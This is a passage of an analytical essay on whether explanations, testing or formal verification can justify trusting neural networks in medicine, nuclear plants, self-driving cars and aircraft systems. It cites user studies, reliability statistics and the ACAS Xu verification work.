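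Explanations also add little when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the extra gain could easily be chance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, software helped 121 participants find 60% to 62% of the infections on average, whether it showed them how well the model performed or explained its predictions with similar cases or the contribution of each input.

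### Explanations written by language models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can write explanations in fluent prose. These explanations are easier to follow than a heatmap, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians working without help named the right skin disease first in only 11.5% of cases. The AI's prediction alone raised this to about 37%, a gain of 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it to about 29%, a gain of 17.7 points. This result is widely repeated, but *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports the gains as percentages instead of percentage points. A relative improvement of 17.7% would have raised accuracy only to 13.5%.

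The 8.1-point difference was not significant (p = 0.268). But fewer than 40 doctors on average saw each kind of explanation, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The written explanations could have been harmless or deprived the doctors of much of the benefit.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the doctors caught the model's errors. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. That is plausible, because medical students relied on the model more. But the doctors were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much in any case.

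The same researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. This task was easier, and people got it right 69.7% of the time on their own. Each person saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Shown with the image | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
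| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Users were most accurate overall with the written explanations, but least accurate with them when the prediction was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, the explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would raise average accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that explanations made users more accurate, even though they made users worse at catching errors. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague explanations more convincing.

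In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, which had little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists to spot errors. But when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with the step-by-step version (30.4% of cases) as with the standard one (30.6%).

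Part of the gain came from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it had to reason step by step and in 75% otherwise. The gain remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but it was no longer significant when they included only cases where every version of the model was equally right or wrong. A third version listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

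Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that included arguments against the AI's answer. They showed high school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems and asked which answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures.

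| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues say that the model's reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures are more favorable than that, since both increased acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. For safety, the last column matters most, and the two-sided arguments did best there. But with such small groups, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

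*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not meaningfully improve accuracy. They increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

### Answers that people can check

In at least one experiment, explanations helped people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a written explanation still reached the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2% compared with 62.5%).

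A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A layperson cannot do this with a photograph of a mole. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld, who similarly argue that explanations rarely help because they do not let people verify the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checking facts with an AI relied most on the underlying evidence, though they also used explanations to judge where the AI might be unreliable.

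If the hospital monitor reports that it raised an alert because the patient is breathing 40 times a minute, the nurse can count the breaths and discover a loose sensor. She cannot check a weight of −0.2 on age this way, whether she reads it in the model itself or in an explanation. When a car brakes automatically, nobody has time to check the reasoning.

### What developers and assessors might catch

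All these experiments study people judging individual outputs, and they cover that task only partly. For example, the clinicians in Jabbour's study answered a web survey, without a patient waiting or other alarms ringing.

The evidence about developers consists mostly of individual cases, such as the asthma rule and the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that, on closer inspection, turned out to treat a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. Its predictions could therefore go wrong if visiting habits changed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used their model's weights to find apartments that it would overprice, although seeing those weights did not help their participants.

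These cases show that developers can find faults this way, but they don't show how often developers look and find nothing. In the earlier example of a method that exposes 60% of faults, finding nothing lowered the chance of a fault from 20% to 9%. If developers recognise only half of the faults the method exposes, the chance falls only to about 15%. A trial with planted faults should therefore count the faults that unsuspecting colleagues notice, not just those the method exposes.

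We can only guess from these experiments whether seeing the reasoning helps assessors catch errors. An assessor has time to work through the details that overwhelmed people pricing apartments, and can ask for tests of unusual cases. But she reads a case written by people who want her approval, so her position is rather like that of Palod's participants who saw only arguments for the answer. She may also be an expert in safety engineering who knows little about lungs.

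### The consequence for both sides

Jabbour's results are strong evidence against the claim that doctors will see from the heatmap when a neural network is wrong. A developer who justifies a network with this claim needs evidence about how doctors behave. Suppose a hospital's network misses 12 of every 100 deteriorating patients, and the safety case assumes that nurses will catch half of those. The estimate of one half has to come from a trial with nurses, which must also count how often they overrule the network when it is right.

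The same applies to a rule list. Its developers cannot assume that nurses will read the rules and notice that the 60-year-old who breathes 40 times a minute gets no alert. This weakens Rudin's argument where it relies on judges and doctors correcting a model case by case. Readable models keep their advantages during development, such as letting developers edit a weight or calculate the maximum deviation from a trusted model, because these do not depend on a busy user noticing anything.

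The warning that an apartment was unusual helped people correct its price whether or not they could see the model's weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect unusual cases. A hospital could use one with either a rule list or a neural network.

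## The case for accepting neural networks on tested performance

If seeing a model's reasoning does so little to help users catch its errors, a hospital might do better to judge the model only by its performance. The philosopher Alex John London, who disputes Caruana's reading of the asthma case, made the general argument for this view in 2019.

### London's argument

People have long expected experts to explain their decisions, and London accepts that some can. A structural engineer knows how loads and materials affect a bridge, so she can tell a client why one part of the design is negotiable and another is not. London thinks doctors are often not in this position. He reasons in five steps:

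1. An explanation is a good reason to trust a decision only if the causal theory behind it is sound.
2. In medicine, such theories are often missing, incomplete or wrong.
3. Doctors already use treatments that work without knowing why they work, and their own judgement is often as opaque as a neural network.
4. A less accurate model misses more disease and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests.
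5. Therefore, nobody should require all medical models to be explainable or interpretable. Careful testing matters more.

London supports the second and third steps with examples of common drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories of disease are also poor guides to which new drugs will succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

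Doctors and researchers have sometimes harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers tried to prevent lung cancer in people at high risk by giving them high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer, and died more often, than the control group.

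These cases are good evidence that an explanation cannot replace a test, but weaker evidence against having both. Surgeons went wrong with radical mastectomy because they relied on an untested theory, whereas a hospital can test an interpretable model as thoroughly as a neural network. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy for this reason.

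London's first step also limits the scope of his argument. Engineers have good causal theories of how a reactor cools or how an aircraft responds to its controls, so by his own standard their explanations deserve some weight. His argument applies better to a car's pedestrian detector, because nobody has a theory of which patterns of pixels show a person.

### The "lethal prejudice" and London's conditions

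London's best-known line is that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He allows that the preference might be acceptable given concrete assurance that it benefits patients enough to make up for the extra errors. Preferring simpler models before looking at the evidence about the models in question is a prejudice, and it is lethal if the better model would have saved someone.

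Suppose again that a rule list misses 30 of every 100 deteriorating patients and a network misses 12. In a hospital where 500 patients deteriorate each year, the rule list would miss 150 and the network 60. A hospital that chose the rule list only because it is readable would give up 90 correct alerts a year. This would lead to fewer than 90 deaths, because nurses would notice some of these patients anyway and treatment would not save all the others.

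Rudin and London disagree less than their slogans imply. Both would allow the network in this example if it passed proper tests. If the two models were equally accurate, Rudin would forbid the network, and London's point about accuracy would be no reason to prefer it. They differ most when the gap in accuracy is small, such as when the rule list misses 14 patients and the network misses 12. Rudin would then want the network's supporters to show that the gain is real and worth the loss of readability, while London would want the rule list's supporters to show that readability helps patients enough to justify the two extra misses.

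London also sets conditions for using an opaque model:

- Regulators should limit it to specific tasks for which developers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.
- Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, and find out where its accuracy breaks down.
- Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with current care in prospective trials, which follow new patients and measure outcomes that matter to them.
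- Hospitals should keep auditing it, because medical practice changes.

These conditions are hard to meet. A high AUC on old records satisfies only part of the second, so a developer with no other evidence cannot rely on London's argument.

### Computational reliabilism

London argues that a good record should count for more than an explanation. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of why a record can justify belief, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilists in general hold that people have good reason for a belief if a reliable process produced it, even if they cannot describe the process.

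Durán and Jongsma's example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, medical staff have good reason to believe that its next dose is right, although none of them can follow the calculation. The formal definition comes from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that earlier ones were right by luck).

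Suppose two programs have each calculated 20 correct doses, one because it is reliable and the other by chance. Only the first gives the staff a reason to trust dose 21, but the two records look the same. The staff therefore need evidence about the process as well as its results. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
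2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification.
3. **A history of successes and failures.** This covers how well the methods used to design, code and run such programs have worked before.
4. **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results.

In *Response to our reviewers*, a reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that the list of indicators is open and has no fixed ranking, and that trust comes in degrees. They accept that a measure of the model's own uncertainty could be another indicator.

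Grote (2023) finds this definition too vague to guide anyone in *The Allure of Simplicity*. The inequality sets no minimum standard, so a model that is slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable. A program that gets 60% of doses right is better than one that gets 50% right, but no hospital should use either. The definition also ignores the size of the errors. A dose 2% too high and one ten times too high are both wrong, but the second is far more likely to kill. An assessor would still have to specify how often the program may fail, how badly, and which test results would lead her to reject it.

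Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot solve the problem of opacity. They say that an explanation of a black box comes from a second algorithm that is also opaque, so we then have to ask whether to trust that one. This argument is persuasive for a heatmap but less so for a short decision tree that imitates a network, because a person can read the tree and a hospital can measure how often it agrees with the network. Durán and Jongsma later suggest transparency as an extra indicator and even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

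Their distinction between trusting a result and acting on it is more useful. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both believe the algorithm and both put safety first. Its reliability gives them good reason to believe the warning but does not settle how they should respond. When a car brakes automatically, nobody is there to judge whether to act on the result, so the developers have to make that judgement in advance and defend it in the safety case.

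### Whether validation is enough

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position by examining the failures of explanation methods. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they warn against making explanation a requirement for clinical use. They say validation should cover many different populations and show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately.

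According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi does want doctors to have transparency about when a model is likely to be wrong. If the hospital's monitor had been trained on few patients over 85, a warning about that would help the 90-year-old's nurse more than a list of weights would.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) distinguishes two positions. On the Validation View, a doctor may use a black box's output if the system has passed the usual tests of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, she may use it only if she also receives a post-hoc explanation. Both views could be false, since validation might be insufficient and explanation unnecessary. For example, a doctor might need validation and a warning about unusual patients, but no explanation.

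Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. He borrows the example of an opaque model that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. If her doctor can say only that the model is accurate, they cannot discuss why this option is better than the others.

The woman does need reasons, but the most important ones concern the treatments: how long similar patients lived after each one, what the side effects were and how sure anyone can be. A post-hoc explanation of the ranking might show that tumour size counted most, which answers none of these questions. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors need to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm. Holm's example is therefore a good reason to reject a bare ranking, but it supports demanding evidence about outcomes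 more strongly than demanding an account of the network. Holm also limits his claim to shared decisions, which leaves out automatic braking and most industrial control.

### From accuracy to patients' health

A different reply accepts that accuracy matters but denies that the most accurate model always does the most good. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard point out that a diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. People do this more if they are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

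With the hospital's figures, differences in how often nurses act on alerts could be large enough to reverse the choice. The network catches 88 of every 100 deteriorating patients and the rule list catches 70. If nurses acted on 75% of the network's correct alerts but 95% of the rule list's, they would respond to 66 of every 100 deteriorating patients with the network and 66.5 with the rule list.

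| | Correct alerts | Share that nurses act on | Patients who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 88 | 75% | 66 |
| Rule list | 70 | 95% | 66.5 |

The rule list would then help about as many patients as the network, and more if the difference in the nurses' response were slightly larger. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that an automatic preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice.

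The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can know the true percentages without watching nurses use both models. London's conditions already call for this, because a prospective trial that measures patients' health also reflects any tendency nurses have to ignore alerts. The objection therefore applies mainly to developers who present accuracy on past records as a benefit to patients. It also doesn't show whether readability is what would make nurses respond, since training or a few months of good results might do so too.

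Researchers can separate these effects by showing people the same predictions with and without explanations and comparing what they do, as the editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends. Some aversion is useful, though. The clinicians who followed Jabbour's biased models had too little, and a display that made nurses trust a model more could do harm.

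Patients may care less about interpretability than its defenders expect. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

### Simpler models and stable performance

Another reason Grote prefers interpretable models is that they may be more stable. He would rather have a model that works reasonably well everywhere than one that performs superbly under some conditions and fails badly under others. He notes that some of the best models in medical imaging owe part of their success to quirks of the benchmark researchers used to compare them, and do worse on another benchmark.

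Grote favours deep networks with some readable parts for images, since he does not expect a small decision tree to read X-rays. His main example is a network that compares suspicious areas of a mammogram with typical cases. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. The study did not compare it with an unrestricted network, so it does not show whether the readable part reduced accuracy. It also did not establish that the readable part made performance more stable. Grote acknowledges that these questions need further experiments.

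Simplicity does not guarantee stability. In Billa and colleagues' test on an unfamiliar range of outcomes, decision trees fell in the rankings although they are among the simplest models. Developers who want stability can measure it directly by testing every candidate model in several hospitals, then choose the one whose lowest score across those hospitals is highest. They may well end up with an interpretable model, but they would have chosen it for its tested performance.

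### How far the drug analogy holds

Supporters of validation often compare a black box to a drug with an unknown mechanism. Grote thinks the comparison fails when a model is used in a new place. A drug trial's results often apply elsewhere if the trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, but a network may fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras or label their data differently. He cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images in a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

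A lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital, and human bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways. A network's weights are also the same everywhere, but its output depends on equipment, habits and record-keeping that nobody thinks of as part of the treatment. Differences in these between hospitals are a form of distribution shift. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that without such a shift, a large enough test gives a good estimate of a model's future performance, whether or not anyone can understand the model.

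But the Thai case does little to support explanation. Poor lighting could also have caused an interpretable model to fail, and a heatmap made during development would not have revealed the clinic's lighting problem, though a trial there would have. Staff could at least see when the network failed to grade an image, whereas a confident wrong diagnosis would not have alerted them to a problem.

Explanation is more useful when the test data have the same fault as the training data, as with the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London with a similar example, a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Varied test data would also expose this reliance on snow, but only if somebody thought to include wolves without snow.

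The analogy with drugs also makes drug testing look better than it is. Cinà and colleagues point out that trial populations often differ from ordinary patients, and that trials are slow, expensive and usually end in failure. They suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins, which would save money and spare patients from testing them. This seems a sensible use of explanations, as long as developers heed London's warning and don't discard a good model merely because its pattern surprises them.

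In some ways software is easier to test than a drug. Researchers can run a network on a million stored scans without risk to anyone, repeat a case with only one detail changed, and record every decision. The analogy with drugs therefore still holds, but approval has to cover the network together with the cameras, patients and software version in the trial. A hospital that changes any of these needs new evidence.

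### Keeping people in control

Cinà and colleagues argue more broadly that validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. They fear that doctors will merely carry out whatever a validated system recommends. They also think AI needs closer oversight than other treatments, because hospitals can adopt it very quickly and because it can rely on false patterns or become unreliable when its inputs change.

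A past trial cannot stop an error made today, so someone has to notice the error and be able to overrule the system or switch it off. That person does not necessarily need an explanation of the network. A nurse can overrule an alert after examining the patient, and a hospital can withdraw a monitor whose rate of missed cases has doubled. In Jabbour's experiment, heatmaps did very little to help clinicians resist a biased model. A doctor who sees an explanation and still follows the wrong advice has no more control than one who sees no explanation.

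Both sides of this dispute use medical imaging machines as an example. Cinà and colleagues observe that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that users need to control. Durán and Jongsma observe that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding how the scanner works. These points are compatible, because operators need to know how the machine fails and what to do about it, but they don't need to know everything that happens inside. Developers can provide the same kind of knowledge about a neural network by testing it until they find its limits.

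Yoon and colleagues connect control with blame. They imagine that a validated model mistakes COVID-19 for a cold and a doctor sends the patient home. They argue that the doctor is more to blame if she understood the model's faulty reasoning than if the model was a black box. That seems fair if she did understand it. But a manufacturer could display an explanation whose fault few doctors would notice, and then blame the doctor for missing it.

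### Where nobody can run a trial

Outside medicine, the trials London wants are often impossible. For example, nobody can randomly assign half a country's nuclear reactors to an experimental controller and count the accidents. Serious accidents are also so rare that even a long record without one may be weak evidence that a system is safe.

Developers then have to rely on the other evidence in Durán and Jongsma's list, much of which comes from simulation. They can compare a controller's answers with known solutions and vary the conditions to see whether its behaviour is robust. But a simulator contains only the hazards its designers put in, and a new design has no history of use. Developers can also run the network alongside the existing system without giving it control, and compare its decisions with the operators' decisions. This shows how the network handles ordinary days, but it provides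 little evidence about emergencies and none about what would have happened if the plant had followed the network's advice. Accepting a network on its record may therefore be poor advice in these sectors, because the relevant record does not exist.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting shows what a good record looks like without randomised trials. Traditional models use the physics of the atmosphere to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture will move. Google DeepMind's model is a neural network trained on past weather. Forecasters cannot check every calculation in either kind of model, but they know the physical laws behind the traditional ones, whereas nobody wrote down the rules that the network follows.

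The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The centre ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools.

In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry reported that the model had predicted storm paths more accurately than the centre's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days. It predicted storm strength only about as accurately as the official forecasts did. Those forecasts are hard to beat because the people who write them can consult many models. But the comparison covers only part of one season, which contains few storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to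 be right or wrong together.

The forecasters have kept the physics-based models and still decide the official forecast. If the network's lead lasts, they may have to ask whether their adjustments make its predictions of a storm's path worse, as happened when people adjusted the model's prices for ordinary apartments. But they have a good reason to stay involved, because the network could be wrong about a storm unlike any in its training data. A large difference between its predictions and those of the physics-based models would be a warning, and forecasters would have time to investigate it.

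Storm forecasting is close to the best possible case for London's view. Each forecast can be checked within days, several models predict the same storm, and a person decides whether to order an evacuation. The forecast also does not affect the storm, so its error is easy to measure. A hospital monitor's alerts, however, can change the outcome they predict. If a nurse responds to an alert and treats the patient in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and the correct alert will then be recorded as false. To judge such a monitor by its record, the hospital has to know what the nurses did as well as what the network predicted.

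## How much confidence testing and formal proof can give

London accepts an opaque model only if developers have tested it carefully. Simple statistics show how much testing a claim needs, and for some safety-critical systems that much testing is infeasible.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose engineers run a system *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

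(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

The engineers want to claim that the failure rate is below *p*. They keep testing until a system with a rate of *p* would have only a 5% chance of getting this far without a failure:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

If there has still been no failure, they can make the claim with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| A hospital monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 deteriorating patients | 300 patients |
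| An emergency shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Self-driving cars cause fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Self-driving cars cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The rates for injuries and deaths are those of American drivers in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that 100 self-driving cars would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, even if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Testing the aircraft system for 3 billion hours would take 342,000 years with one copy running, or 342 years with a thousand.

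A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours, which is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the chance that at least one of them fails.

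Ordinary software has the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, a requirement ten times stricter than the one in the table. Engineers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs along the way does not help much, because the common bugs appear first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. For one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug the programmers had to remove would take 340,000 years to appear.

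Even self-driving cars twice as safe as human drivers have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If deaths occur, engineers have to estimate the death rate. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Larger fleets make some of these distances practical. If 2,500 cars each drove 200 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in a year and a half. But a company running that many cars has already put them into service, so the evidence comes too late to justify the decision to do so.

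### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs less testing. Suppose she is 90% confident, before the cars have driven at all, that they are at least 100 times safer than the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To be cautious, she assumes that if she is wrong, the true rate is only just above the limit, where it is hardest to detect. If *L* is the limit per mile, then after *n* miles without a death the odds that the cars meet it are at least

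(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(*n*(*L* − *L*/100)).

Her confidence reaches 95% when the odds reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, always assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also gives 69 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

Most of the saving comes from the assessor's starting point:

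| Initial confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the limit | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts undecided saves almost no testing, while one who starts with 95% confidence needs no testing because she has assumed the conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is right that high initial confidence could make road testing feasible, but the developers then have to justify that confidence.

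A good development process may justify limited confidence in a product. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product every time developers have used it. With no other information, the probability that it will do so again after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten. This calculation assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones were reliable enough, which raises the original problem of how to establish a product's reliability.

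Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, suggest basing initial confidence in a network on how its developers collected the data, trained the network and verified some of its properties. They present this as an initial idea, and turning such evidence into a number like 90% remains an open problem. They also describe the goal of development as a network that might be perfect, as some engineers do for simple conventional software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects that hope for self-driving cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. Assuming imperfection seems safer for any network that interprets camera images.

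Strong initial confidence can also increase the amount of testing needed after bad results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a case in which 43 people die during testing, about the number expected over 5 billion miles from cars 20% safer than human drivers. The conservative method would then require 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods, because so many deaths contradict the assessor's initial belief.

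### Why good results may not carry over

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same, which requires both the system and the conditions to stay the same. Developers rarely leave a neural network unchanged for long. When they retrain one to correct an error, its behaviour can change for any input, including inputs unrelated to the error. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's study for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that nobody can feasibly predict these changes, so developers have to repeat the tests after every update. A record of 275 million miles spread over 20 versions of the software is therefore much weaker evidence than the same mileage with a single version.

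A change in operating conditions can invalidate test results even if the network stays the same. Suppose a network passes 30,000 tests without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but it always fails in one rare condition, such as low sun on a wet road. If this condition accounts for 1 in 100,000 test cases, there is a 74% chance that the tests never include it. If it then occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases in use, the failure rate will be at least ten times the claimed limit. Adelard points out that developers therefore have to specify how often each kind of input will occur as well as which inputs are possible. A slowly deteriorating sensor can be enough to make the old results misleading.

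Test results can also be misleading if a model has learned a shortcut, such as recognising collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. Statistics from 30,000 patients with tubes may be correct for those patients without showing how well the model works on the patients it is meant to diagnose.

Engineers also learn little from tests about how a neural network will handle inputs between the ones they tried. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 30-tonne lorry, because more weight means more stress. Adelard explains that a network's output, by contrast, can change abruptly between similar inputs. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993, but engineers can at least read conventional code to see where its behaviour changes.

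Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the confidence that nuclear safety requires. Its argument is strongest against the claim that a network has no dangerous errors, since engineers could establish this only by testing every possible input. A large random sample can support the weaker claim that dangerous errors are rare in use, even if engineers don't know how the network behaves between the test points, as long as the sample represents real conditions. Collecting such a sample is feasible for a hospital monitor that may miss 1 patient in 100. For a reactor, Adelard's conclusion is hard to dispute because there are hardly any representative emergencies to sample.

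Even a high score on a representative test can be misleading if a system has to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

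Repetition alone explains much of this drop, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent attempts has only an 89% chance of being right on all four. Kelly and colleagues also built their test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well these models do on easy questions in general. Still, a car's pedestrian detector makes far more than four decisions on every journey, and a developer who reports only its accuracy on single images leaves out how likely it is to miss someone during a journey.

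### How formal verification works

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether by covering every input in a stated range. The hospital's two-neuron network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the hospital wants a proof that the network raises an alert for every patient aged up to 100 who breathes at least 30 times a minute. A verifier looks for a counterexample, which here means a patient in this group whose total is 1.5 or less. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are four cases:

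| Neurons that are on | Oxygen saturation this requires | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | At least 97.5% and at most 60% | Impossible |
| First only | At most 60% | 13.5 |
| Second only | At least 97.5% | 2.6 |
| Both | No simple limit | 3.3 |

No case allows a total of 1.5 or less, so there is no counterexample and the hospital has its proof. Within each case the network is a weighted sum, so the lowest total is easy to find. If the hospital asked instead for a proof that every patient with a saturation below 90% gets an alert, the verifier would find a counterexample in the 90-year-old who breathes six times a minute.

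### ACAS Xu

The best-known verified networks come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both aircraft's speeds, to choose between five kinds of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn left or right. The designers calculated the best advice in advance for a grid of possible situations and stored a score for each option in a table. Even after they thinned out the grid, the table took about 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on board. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which reduced the memory to a few megabytes.

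This solved the storage problem but made the advice harder to check. An engineer can look up any entry in a table, but the networks only approximate those entries and also produce advice for all the situations between them.

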